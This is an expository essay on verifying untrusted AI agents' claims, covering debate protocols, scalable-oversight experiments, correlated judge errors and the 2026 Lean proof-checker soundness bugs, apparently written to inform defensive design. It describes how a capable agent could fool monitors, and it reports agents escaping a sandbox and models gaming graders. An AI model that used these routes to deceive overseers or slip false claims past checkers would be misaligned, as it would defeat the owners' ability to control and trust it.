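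In his blog post *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the result exciting in theory but doubts that it will lead to attacks on real systems, because the situations it covers are still highly contrived. This is reassuring when an independent party writes the program, but an agent that writes its own program and then proves something about it could deliberately create such a situation. An owner who relies on these proofs should at least keep the agent from choosing the program.

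### Proofs that a neural network ran

Some companies and researchers want to apply these methods to AI models themselves. A customer who pays for a large model may want to know that the provider didn't run a smaller one instead. A *zero-knowledge* proof can show this without revealing the model's parameters, because it discloses nothing except that the claim is true.

These proofs still take a long time to produce. According to *DiFR* (2025), one system takes about 2,646 seconds per token, or piece of a word, for Llama-2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. Another, zkLLM, takes 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version, after 986 seconds of preparation. If both steps had to be repeated for each token of a 2,000-token answer, the preparation would take about 23 days and the proof more than 18.

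Checking a proof takes much less time than producing one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM takes 388.3 seconds to produce a 183-kilobyte proof for Llama-2-7B, which a verifier can check in 2.36 seconds. In the paper's own, far faster protocol, the provider commits to all the values inside the network in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals the ones along a path through it, which the customer checks in about 12 milliseconds. This proof is larger, at about 1.7 megabytes, and the protocol replaces the cryptographic assumptions with an assumption about how neural networks behave, called separability. Fewer people have tried to defeat separability than the cryptographic assumptions, so it seems a weak basis for a check that a powerful agent must pass.

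*NanoZK* (2026) reduces the waiting time by producing a separate proof of a few kilobytes for each layer of the network. Different computers can work on different layers at the same time, so the wait depends on the slowest layer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves a claim about the outcome of training. Producing the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds and checking it takes less than half a second, with proofs of 17 to 20 megabytes.

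All these systems show which computation ran, but not that its result is safe. Suppose the owner has approved a model to manage the account. A proof could establish that this model read the invoice and proposed to pay 400. That would rule out that someone had secretly swapped the model, but the payment would still take the balance from 500 to 100.

### Models that prove their answers

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) studies *self-proving* models, which are trained to prove to a verifier that their answers are correct. The verifier is an ordinary program that people have written and analysed. For every question, it must reject wrong answers except with a small probability s. The model only has to do well on average. Its *verifiability* is the probability that it convinces the verifier that its answer is correct, for a question drawn from a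 given distribution. If this probability is β, the answer is correct with probability at least β − s.

This division of guarantees suits a system that accepts or rejects each answer, because an accepted proof supports that particular answer. A test score of 90 per cent leaves the owner unsure whether any given answer is correct.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 84 and 30 it is 6. The model supplies two further numbers, here −1 and 3, such that

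(−1) · 84 + 3 · 30 = 6.

The verifier checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, so none can be larger than 6.

A small language model trained only to give answers was almost always right but couldn't supply such proofs. Training it on examples of successful exchanges with the verifier brought its verifiability to 60.3 per cent, and further training that rewarded accepted proofs raised this to 78.3 per cent. The best result, 96.0 per cent, came from examples that also spelled out the intermediate steps of the calculation. The model therefore had to learn to prove answers separately from learning to find them.

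The task is very simple. Each new kind of question needs its own verifier and, with these methods, its own model. Rewarding a model for accepted proofs has since become a standard way to train language models. This makes the verifier's soundness more important, because if the verifier accepts some false proofs, the training rewards the model for finding them.

### Debate

The protocols above need an exact description of the computation, but many questions, such as whether a contract is fair, depend on human judgement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models a person as a *black box*, which answers questions but has no known program. The paper points out that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem fail for computations that consult a black box. Sumcheck gives some idea why. It needs the value of a formula at numbers such as 5 and 7, although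 the formula's variables stand for "yes" and "no". A person judging a contract can't supply that value, because they can only consider cases where each variable is "yes" or "no".

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way round this called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. The three proved that if both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, a judge who runs in polynomial time can decide every problem in PSPACE. The result still holds when the computation consults a black box.

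Suppose Alice claims that a computation of a trillion steps ends with "yes", and Bob disputes it. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If her final answer is wrong, at least one of the two halves contains an error, and Bob picks a half that does. They repeat this until only one step is left, after about 40 rounds, and the judge checks that step. If Alice has told the truth throughout, every half Bob could pick is correct.

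The judge can decide a debate after reading very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a debate in which Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value of that gate and the values of its two inputs. For a circuit with a billion gates, this is 33 bits.

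But debate is sound only if an honest debater is present and able to find the error. If Bob cooperates with Alice, he can point to a gate that is correct, and the judge will accept a false claim. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists the method's assumptions that the debaters have the right incentives and equal abilities, and that one of them is truthful. Debate therefore isn't independent of agent power, because it needs a second agent powerful enough to match the first. The owner also needs some reason to expect that second agent to be honest.

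### Keeping the honest debater's task feasible

Real debaters have limited computing power, so the 2018 theorem is weak evidence about whether an honest AI would win. The 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras is *doubly efficient*. For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to about T log T, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. The judge's time grows with log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant as T grows.

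In the main version of the protocol, human answers may vary from one occasion to the next. The number of judgements needed then grows with K², where K measures how much a small shift in people's answers can change the final result. With the published constants, one disputed step takes about 20 million judgements even when K is 1, although the version formalized in Lean uses different constants. The theorem shows how the number of judgements grows, but nobody could run this exact protocol with human judges.

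The honest debater also has to write out an argument that people could check in full if they had enough time. This may be impossible for some of a very capable AI's conclusions. The debaters could instead break a claim into parts and argue only about the parts in dispute, but a dishonest debater can then exploit the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020.

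Suppose x is the product of two huge primes, and Alice claims that x is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and x into ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can quickly check that x isn't prime, so he knows that one of her claims is false. To show which one, he would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either. She only has to break an easy question into parts too hard for both of them. Arguments of this kind arose spontaneously in earlier debate experiments.

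*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task so that he doesn't have to locate the error. Alice still divides her claim into parts, and Bob estimates how likely each part is to be true. Alice must then pick one and say whether his estimate is too high or too low. If one part in ten is false and neither of them can tell which, Bob gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true part, for which Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. If she uses the same trick in the next round, the error falls to a hundredth. Confusing Bob therefore brings her very little reward, because her reward depends on the size of his error.

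The guarantee for honest provers rests on two main assumptions. Alice must be able to answer every question that can come up in the debate, and her argument must be *stable*, so that no conclusion depends on a small change in the probabilities. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρε, for a modest number ρ. The researchers give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support, where changing the results of a few studies doesn't change the majority and ρ is 4. If an argument is unstable, Alice loses even when she is right, so correct claims are rejected rather than false ones accepted. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who then joined as authors found and fixed the error.

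This protocol is poorly suited to long formal proofs, because every step has to hold. If Alice repeatedly halves a trillion-step proof, ρ is 2 and there are about 40 levels. The theorem then guarantees her a reward of only 1/2⁴¹ for the truth. Bob's work grows with the square of the precision needed to detect that reward, a factor of more than 10²⁴, so checking the trillion steps directly would take him far less work. His work also grows exponentially with the number of parts at each level, so Alice can't use many.

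The theorem's guarantee is also too weak for a gate. It bounds Alice's average error rate over a given distribution of questions. This makes sense for training, where occasional errors do limited damage. But an agent could be right about nearly every payment and wrong about the one that empties the account, and its average error rate would hardly change. Sumcheck's error bound, in contrast, applies to each false claim separately.

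Chen and colleagues ask when a single prover is enough for questions that involve human judgement. Other researchers had already proved that no such protocol can work for every computation. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore consider *robust* computations, whose result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers change, so the verifier can check a random sample. One of their protocols needs a number of judgements proportional to 1/ε. For a computation that tolerates errors in 1 per cent of answers, that is a constant times 100, however many judgements the full computation would use. This protocol is sound only against provers with limited computing power. Another is sound against any prover but needs more judgements and more work from the verifier.

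It is reasonable to expect a vote among many people to be robust, because the result shouldn't depend on a few careless voters. Robustness is harder to get when one bad item makes the whole answer wrong. If one payment in a list of a thousand is unauthorised, a random sample of 100 payments would miss it nine times out of ten.

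## Verifiers that are models or people

The theorems about debate assume a judge who reliably answers small questions. Many safety claims need such a judge because nobody knows how to state them formally. A checker can confirm that a payment leaves at least 300 in the account, but not that the invoice is honest or that the supplier had a fair reason to raise the price. To verify those claims, an owner has to ask a person or a trained model.

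Like a checker, a trained model with fixed parameters and no randomness has a fixed acceptance set. A checker's rules give people a reason to believe that everything in its set is true, but training gives no comparable reason. The model's set almost certainly contains false claims with persuasive arguments, so the owner is safe only while the agent doesn't find them. People are even less predictable, since a tired reviewer may approve an argument they would have rejected when rested.

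### Oversight across a skill gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how much it matters that the agent is more capable than its overseer. They had language models play games in which a *guard* tries to stop an *attacker*, and rated the players with the Elo system from chess. Each model has one rating as a guard, E_G, and another as an attacker, E_H, chosen to fit the results of games between all pairs of models. The guard's predicted chance of winning is

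1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings the guard wins half the time, and with a rating 400 points lower it wins one game in 11.

The researchers then compared these ratings with general skill, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected that models below some level of general skill couldn't play the game, that above that level the game rating would rise in a straight line, and that past a second level more skill would make no difference.

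They first tried this on a counting game. Two players take turns to raise a count by 1 to 4, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who opens with 1 and then says 6, 11, 16 and 21 beats any opponent, and the ratings levelled off once models were capable enough to find the best strategy. A checker without bugs is in the position of that player, because no amount of cleverness on the other side changes the result. Nobody knows such a strategy for the four games that Engels and colleagues used to represent oversight:

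| Game | The guard's task | Who gains more from general skill | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the killer among them | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must pick the right side after two debaters argue | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find malicious behaviour hidden in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | Guard | 9.4% |

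The last column assumes *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still, until the chain covers the whole gap of 400 points in general skill. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Engels and colleagues calculated the result for between 1 and 20 steps and kept the best, so overseeing the strongest model directly, in one step, would do no better on the same curves. The percentages are predicted from fitted lines rather than observed in play. Debate has a far higher figure than the other games, but its judge could be right half the time by tossing a coin, while a guard playing at random in the other games would almost never win.

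The experiments don't suggest that a stronger agent always has an advantage. In Debate, more skilled judges did better on one set of questions while more skilled debaters gained almost nothing, but on another set skill hardly mattered for either side. In Backdoor Code, stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their backdoors worked, and the working ones were no harder to detect. The attackers were all models from 2025 or earlier, instructed to misbehave in a simplified setting, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

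A gate would need much higher success rates in any case. Engels and colleagues give a formula for repeated oversight in which one failure means permanent loss of control. If each round succeeds 99 per cent of the time, the chance of keeping control falls below one half after 69 rounds. In the sumcheck protocol, the owner can reduce the chance of error to below one in 10¹⁶ by choosing a large enough field.

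### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at what a weak judge gains from a debate. A strong model solved a programming problem or a grid puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model, acting separately as a critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also heard some solutions defended without a critic. The researchers chose problems with test cases or hidden answers, so they knew when the judge was wrong.

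The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100 for three of the five pairs of models, mostly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions, and made no measurable difference for the other two. Debate helped only when two conditions were both met: the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Without a critic, one judge, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, this fell to between 16 and 31 per cent. Elasky and colleagues treat the two conditions as a hypothesis because they compared only five pairs.

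Where debate worked, the judge scored within 3 points of the critic. So the judge became about as reliable as the critic, which is a large gain if the critic is honest. The critics in this experiment could agree or disagree, and nobody instructed them to mislead. An owner who used a second copy of an untrusted agent as the critic could not be sure the critic was honest, and a critic that endorsed every bad payment would make the judge worse.

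A judge's starting beliefs matter too. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further in whichever direction it already leaned. The researchers gave the model either a true or a false belief before it judged a debate. In one version, accuracy rose by 7.6 percentage points for judges that started with the true belief and fell by 9.1 for those that started with the false one. The average hardly moved, so anyone who looked only at average accuracy would miss both effects. An agent that knew where a judge was mistaken could choose claims that exploit those mistakes.

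Training an agent on a judge's verdicts puts more pressure on the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes such training with a deliberately weakened judge. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones held up worst when it heard only one debater, better when a second debater replied, and best when the first could then answer the reply. With a standard judge, letting the first debater answer brought no advantage. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that rebuttals changed almost no verdicts, but they didn't train anything on those verdicts.

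Something similar may happen in commercial models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is one user's impression, but it fits what we would expect if training rewards a model for any answer the grader accepts, true or not.

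### Training a prover to be clear

Another approach is to train the prover so that a weak verifier can follow it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes training three kinds of model in alternation. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. "Helpful" provers learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers learned to write incorrect ones that it would accept. During training, the helpful provers became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool.

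The researchers also gave the solutions to people who had limited time to check them. As training went on, these people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. The second result matters more for a gate, because an owner can't tell from a solution's clarity which kind of prover wrote it. The verifier may have become more robust against the provers used in training, but it has no error bound that covers a stronger prover it wasn't trained against. The verifier for self-proving models does have such a bound, because people designed it for a problem they could analyse.

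Training for clarity can also make a model less accurate, an effect called the legibility tax. A follow-up, *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), avoids this by leaving the model that solves the problem unchanged and training a second model to translate its solution into a form that a verifier can check. The translations became easier to follow without any loss of accuracy, although the researchers have not yet measured the improvement with human readers. This approach would suit a gate with a formal checker, since a bad translation would fail the check. If the verifier is a trained model, however, the translator is another model that might learn to persuade it.

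### Judging AI safety research

Mathematics problems are convenient for experiments because they have known answers, but oversight often concerns questions without known answers, including questions about AI safety. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer.

A Claude model wrote the proposals. Ten researchers scored them individually, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with these labels 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and no other model did clearly better than guessing.

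Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Thinking longer helped Fable 5, whose accuracy rose from 48 per cent at its lowest effort setting to 60 per cent at its highest.

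A low score on TASTE doesn't prove bad judgement, because the labels record what experts preferred and nobody carried out the studies. A model that understood the subject better than the experts could also score badly. Before discussion and filtering, the experts agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. These objections to the benchmark are fair, but an owner who relied on expert judgement would face the same problem. Experts who disagree this much about a proposal can't easily tell whether a model that disagrees with them is wiser or is misleading them.

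Models seem to do much better when a measurement determines the result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks, in which they designed experiments and drew conclusions while another program wrote and ran the code. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computation as the best human expert to reach the same result. Designing experiments is a different task from judging proposals, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. When Anthropic automated some of its safety research in August 2026, it chose problems where an objective benchmark determines whether a fix works, citing an argument that flawed human judgement can miss errors on tasks without one.

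### What a second verifier adds

An owner who doubts one model's verdict can ask another. How much this helps depends on how independent the verifiers are in the third sense, which means having separate origins and not sharing errors.

Suppose two verifiers each approve 10 per cent of harmful actions, and an action needs approval from both. If their errors are unrelated, 1 per cent of harmful actions get through. If they make exactly the same errors, 10 per cent do, and the second verifier adds nothing. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes this range with a classical result, the Fréchet bounds. The rate at which both are wrong can't exceed the better verifier's error rate, and it falls below the product of the two rates only if one verifier tends to be right where the other is wrong.

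Let a and b be the two error rates and ρ the correlation between the errors, where 0 means unrelated. Then the share of harmful actions that both approve is

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)).

The paper found a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of models that judged the same claims. In the example, this would let 3.25 per cent of harmful actions through. The second verifier would still catch about two-thirds of what the first one misses, but more than three times as many harmful actions would pass as if their errors were independent. A much weaker second verifier, with an error rate of 30 per cent but errors uncorrelated with the first's, would let slightly fewer through, at 3 per cent.

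More capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how similar models' answers are after adjusting for the agreement that comes from both being accurate, and found that similarity rises with capability. Differences in question difficulty explained little of the trend. The paper also found that model judges favour models similar to themselves, so a judge that resembles the agent may both miss its errors and overrate its work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and found that they gave the same wrong answer more often when they were more accurate, or when they shared a developer or a base architecture.

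Choosing a verifier from another company should therefore help, though perhaps not much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests that the companies train on much of the same internet text and fine-tune their models in similar ways. The figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the paper defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (1 or 0), and the outcome is the same for every model. A surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and two forecasters who answered "50 per cent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief.

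Two models can reach the same answer by different routes, so their internal activity might be more independent than their answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* tested this with *probes*, small classifiers that read this activity instead of the answer. Probes reduced the share of false claims that both verifiers accepted from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent because they made fewer errors. The remaining errors were at least as correlated as before, at 0.28.

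Researchers measured these correlations on questions they had not chosen to fool anyone. An agent chooses its own claims, so it can search for one that both verifiers would accept. Even an agent with no skill at searching can keep trying. If each harmful proposal has a 3.25 per cent chance of passing, and the agent makes 100 unrelated ones, the chance that at least one passes is 96 per cent. Separately written proof checkers can also share faults, but developers can repair a fault once someone finds it. A blind spot shared by two trained models may have no identifiable location to repair in either model.

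### Small steps, and permission to refuse

A weaker verifier can help itself by requiring the agent to break a claim into small steps and by rejecting anything it doesn't follow, but most of these experiments don't let it do either. The debate theorems depend heavily on breaking claims into steps, because the judge then has to settle only one small dispute. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can turn a vague question, such as whether an experiment is well designed, into smaller objections that a judge can assess more reliably, but they didn't test this.

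Breaking a claim into steps helps if people or models make fewer mistakes about the steps than about the whole claim. If the claim is false and the steps would together establish it, at least one step is false, and the verifier only has to catch one false step. But the agent decides where to put the false step, and it will choose the kind of step that this verifier judges worst. The relevant figure is therefore the verifier's accuracy on that kind of step, rather than its average accuracy across all steps.

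Honest arguments also become less likely to pass. If a reviewer wrongly rejects 1 per cent of correct steps, and these mistakes are independent, a correct argument of 1,000 steps will pass about once in 23,000 attempts. The owner could let the agent rewrite rejected steps, which lets many good arguments pass but also gives a dishonest agent unlimited attempts to find wording that the reviewer accepts.

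Christiano's advice to send back unclear cases stops a more capable agent from getting past the reviewer merely by being incomprehensible. It doesn't stop arguments that seem clear but are wrong. The people who checked the sneaky prover's solutions were free to reject them, but they became worse at noticing when they should. A reviewer therefore needs a way to test each step that doesn't depend on feeling that they understand it.

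Such tests exist for some informal claims. Nobody can prove formally that an invoice is honest, but an owner can require an order with the same number, a signature from the warehouse and a price that matches the contract. A clerk or a simple program can check each of these without weighing the agent's arguments. These checks won't catch a forged signature, and somebody has to judge whether passing them is enough reason to pay. The owner can decide this before the agent proposes any payment, with time to consult others, and then apply the same checks to every invoice.

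## Flaws that AI systems found in proof checkers

A proof checker doesn't get tired or respond to flattery, but it is a program and may contain mistakes. The dangerous kind is a *soundness bug*, which makes a checker accept a proof of a false statement. People who look for these bugs usually try to prove False, a built-in statement that, like 0 = 1, implies every other statement. In 2026, people working with AI systems found soundness bugs in some of the most widely used checkers.

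### From March to September 2026

In March, Tristan Stérin used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and tips from experts to search several checkers for flaws. The search produced seven proofs of False in Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. It produced none in Lean's official kernel, but two in nanoda, Chris Bailey's independent checker for Lean, and one in lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's checker written in Lean itself.

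The official kernel's clean record lasted until July, when Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel didn't check one kind of definition for leftover variables. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), which announced the fix on 22 July, an attacker could exploit the bug only by running code in the same process as the kernel. Such code could already get a false theorem accepted in more direct ways, so the developers didn't consider the bug a new line of attack.

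Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of False and reported it. When the kernel translated certain data types into a simpler internal form, it dropped some of their arguments before checking them. The developers had a fix an hour after the report, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced it the same day. This time the flaw could be exploited through the proof itself, without running code next to the kernel.

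The developers then reviewed the kernel more thoroughly. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists 12 changes to the kernel and related code. Five fix soundness bugs, including the two from July, and most of the rest add checks as a precaution.

Eleven days later they fixed three more, all of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported, using the company's internal models. One was in the cache of earlier comparisons, where the kernel's result could depend on its previous results. An OpenAI agent turned this bug into two exploits. Another was in the test for whether an expression is a proposition. If the kernel couldn't determine this, it treated the expression as not a proposition instead of rejecting it, and so skipped a later safeguard. The third was the memory error that needs at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0*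 (2026) explains that all three require a deliberately constructed input, so they matter only to people who check proofs from a source they don't trust, as the owner of a gate does.

In September, a security company using GPT-5.6 to try out a new method of code review found a flaw outside Lean's kernel. Lean lets a proof use compiled code for a calculation, which is faster than having the kernel do it, but the kernel then accepts the result without checking it. For one function that extracts pieces of text, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different answers on extreme inputs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows the result, a tiny proof of the theorem with the blue ticks that Lean's editor puts beside finished proofs. Lean's developers fixed a related memory error within about three hours of the report and the mismatch within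 five days. Listing the proof's axioms in Lean would have revealed the trick, because each use of compiled code appears there as an extra axiom.

If at least some of these flaws were already in Lean's official kernel in March, that month's search made the kernel look sounder than it was. The difference between the searches can't be attributed to better models alone, because different people did the later ones and may have spent more time on them. But an owner who installed the kernel in spring because a strong AI had failed to break it would have been relying on the kind of failed search that Kang and Kim warn about.

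### Keeping the agent's code away from the checker

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean is processing it, so an owner who opens an agent's file in the usual way also runs any programs the agent put in it. Mathematicians use such programs to automate dull steps and define new notation, but malicious ones could change what a theorem's text means or tamper with Lean itself.

Lean's developers offer a tool called Comparator for checking proofs that may be malicious. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the current Lean Language Reference, recommends always using Comparator for such proofs and classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as malicious. An earlier version of the reference gave proof marketplaces and prize competitions as examples of high-risk uses, and the current version adds "unaligned AI".

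Reservoir's *Comparator*, the tool's page in Lean's package index, explains how it separates producing a proof from checking it:

1. The owner writes a *challenge*, a file that contains the statement without a proof. The agent submits a *solution*, which contains the same statement with a proof.
2. Comparator processes the solution in a sandbox, which limits what the agent's code can do to the rest of the computer.
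3. It exports the definitions and proofs to a plain data file.
4. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the statement and every definition behind it are the same in both files, and that the proof uses only axioms the owner has allowed.
5. The kernel checks the exported proof.

Comparator would have stopped some of the 2026 attacks. Hulin's bug doesn't affect its users, because the agent's code never runs in the same process as the kernel that accepts or rejects the proof. The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fails at step 4, because it uses an extra axiom that the owner wouldn't have allowed. But Comparator doesn't stop the Collatz bug, because the exported file still contains the faulty data type and the official kernel doesn't check that type. Two of the five soundness bugs in the 10 August list affected people who used Comparator with only the official kernel.

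The tool also adds to the trusted base. Its guarantees assume that the sandbox holds, that the owner has never compiled the agent's file outside it, and that the program runs without administrator rights. The recommended command includes a setting that guards against a known hole in the sandbox, which a future version of Linux is due to close. Agents escaped from a supposedly secure environment at OpenAI in July, so an owner has reason to worry about the sandbox.

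A gate could avoid most of that worry by accepting only exported files. The agent would process its own Lean code on its own computer and submit the resulting plain data. The gate would read the file, compare the statement with the obligation it had written, and run the kernel, but it would never run the agent's code.

### Several checkers at once

An owner can also require several independently written checkers to accept a proof. As with two models, how much this helps depends on whether the checkers share faults. If two checkers each accept 1 per cent of an attacker's false proofs and their faults are independent, 0.01 per cent get past both. If they instead share a fault that makes both accept 0.5 per cent of the false proofs, at least 0.5 per cent get past both, and adding a third checker with the same fault doesn't lower that minimum.

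The record from July and August contains both kinds of fault:

| What went wrong | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some arguments of a data type went unchecked | Affected | Not affected | Affected |
| Answers depended on earlier comparisons | Affected | Caught both exploits | Not reported |
| The kernel treated "cannot tell" as "no" | Affected | Accepted the false proof | Probably not affected |
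| A memory counter could overflow | Affected | Not affected | Not reported |

None of these four flaws affected all three checkers, if the developers are right about lean4lean in the third row. This is encouraging, but the false proof in that row would still have passed a check by both the official kernel and nanoda.

Copying is one source of shared faults. Lean4lean had the Collatz bug because its handling of data types was translated from the official kernel's. The Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes one newer program as written from scratch and "Not a nanoda fork", which suggests that some other checkers are. Programmers working separately can also misread the same difficult rule or overlook the same odd case. An owner therefore learns little from the number of checkers without knowing where their code came from.

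*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, posted by skybrian on the forum Tildes, quotes the developers' account of how Kumar's Collatz proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda. The file exploited a different bug in each checker. The official kernel never checked the faulty part of the proof, while nanoda checked that part but skipped a different check. Since lean4lean shared the official kernel's bug, adding it as a third checker might well have made no difference.

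In the notation of acceptance sets, a gate that needs approval from two checkers accepts only pairs in

Acc(C₁) ∩ Acc(C₂).

If at least one of the two checkers accepts only true statements, no agent can get a false statement past both. If each accepts some false statements, both may accept the same one, even if they have no bug in common. Comparator's documentation correctly says that running it with nanoda switched on assumes at least one of the two kernels is correct. The current guidance instead calls for no single bug to affect all the checkers at once, which doesn't rule out the Collatz case.

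The figure of 0.01 per cent assumes that an attacker picks attacks without knowing which checkers they will fool. But an agent that has found a bug in each checker can try to build a proof that uses both. The risk from such an agent depends on how often every checker in the gate has a bug the agent knows about. Suppose each of two checkers has such a bug on one day in ten. If the bugs occur independently, both checkers have one on three or four days a year. On those days, the agent can get anything approved if the two bugs can work in a single proof.

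The two discoveries may be related. Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda bug, and Bailey's project fixed it, only a week before the Lean bug came to light. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. The Lean developer Joachim Breitner suggests that both bugs surfaced at about the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available. If Breitner is right, each new generation of models will expose flaws in many checkers at once, and an owner will be least safe in the weeks after a new model is released. The developers advise keeping every checker up to date.

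Requiring unanimity also makes a gate refuse more valid proofs. The Lean Kernel Arena tests its 36 checkers on 150 valid proofs and on invalid ones. On 28 November, the official kernel accepted all 150 valid proofs, lean4lean wrongly rejected seven, nanoda declined two, and con-leche, a newer checker, declined those two and four others. A gate that required all four to accept a proof would have refused 13 valid proofs, about 9 per cent. Many of these tests are deliberately unusual, so the rate for everyday proofs would probably be lower.

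### Proving the checker correct

People can also try to prove that a checker accepts only valid proofs. Carneiro (2024) attempted this for Lean with *Lean4Lean*, presented as the first complete checker for the current version of Lean apart from the official one, and reported that it was only 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official checker. Lean4Lean is itself written in Lean, which is designed for both programs and proofs, so people can state and prove theorems about its code.

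That work is unfinished, and the current guidance calls lean4lean "partially verified". The data types behind the Collatz bug belong to one of the last areas its proofs don't cover, so the bug that lean4lean inherited was in unproved code. A partial proof is most valuable if it covers the complicated parts of a checker, but those are also the hardest to prove correct.

By December 2026, Lean shipped with two checkers that its developers describe simply as verified: con-leche, written in Lean, and con-ron, written in Rust. Neither accepts any of the Arena's invalid proofs. The Arena's test collection includes an export named con-leche, which presumably contains the checker and the proofs about it. The official kernel accepts this export. Con-leche does too, but that adds no evidence that the checker is correct, since a faulty checker might also accept a faulty proof of its own correctness.

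This looks circular, because an existing checker has to check the proof that a new checker is correct. That is less worrying if honest people write the proof, since a bug in the existing checker would matter only if they ran into it by accident. An untrusted agent looks for bugs on purpose. If it writes the proof, it could use a bug in the existing checker to install a new one with a bug of its choosing.

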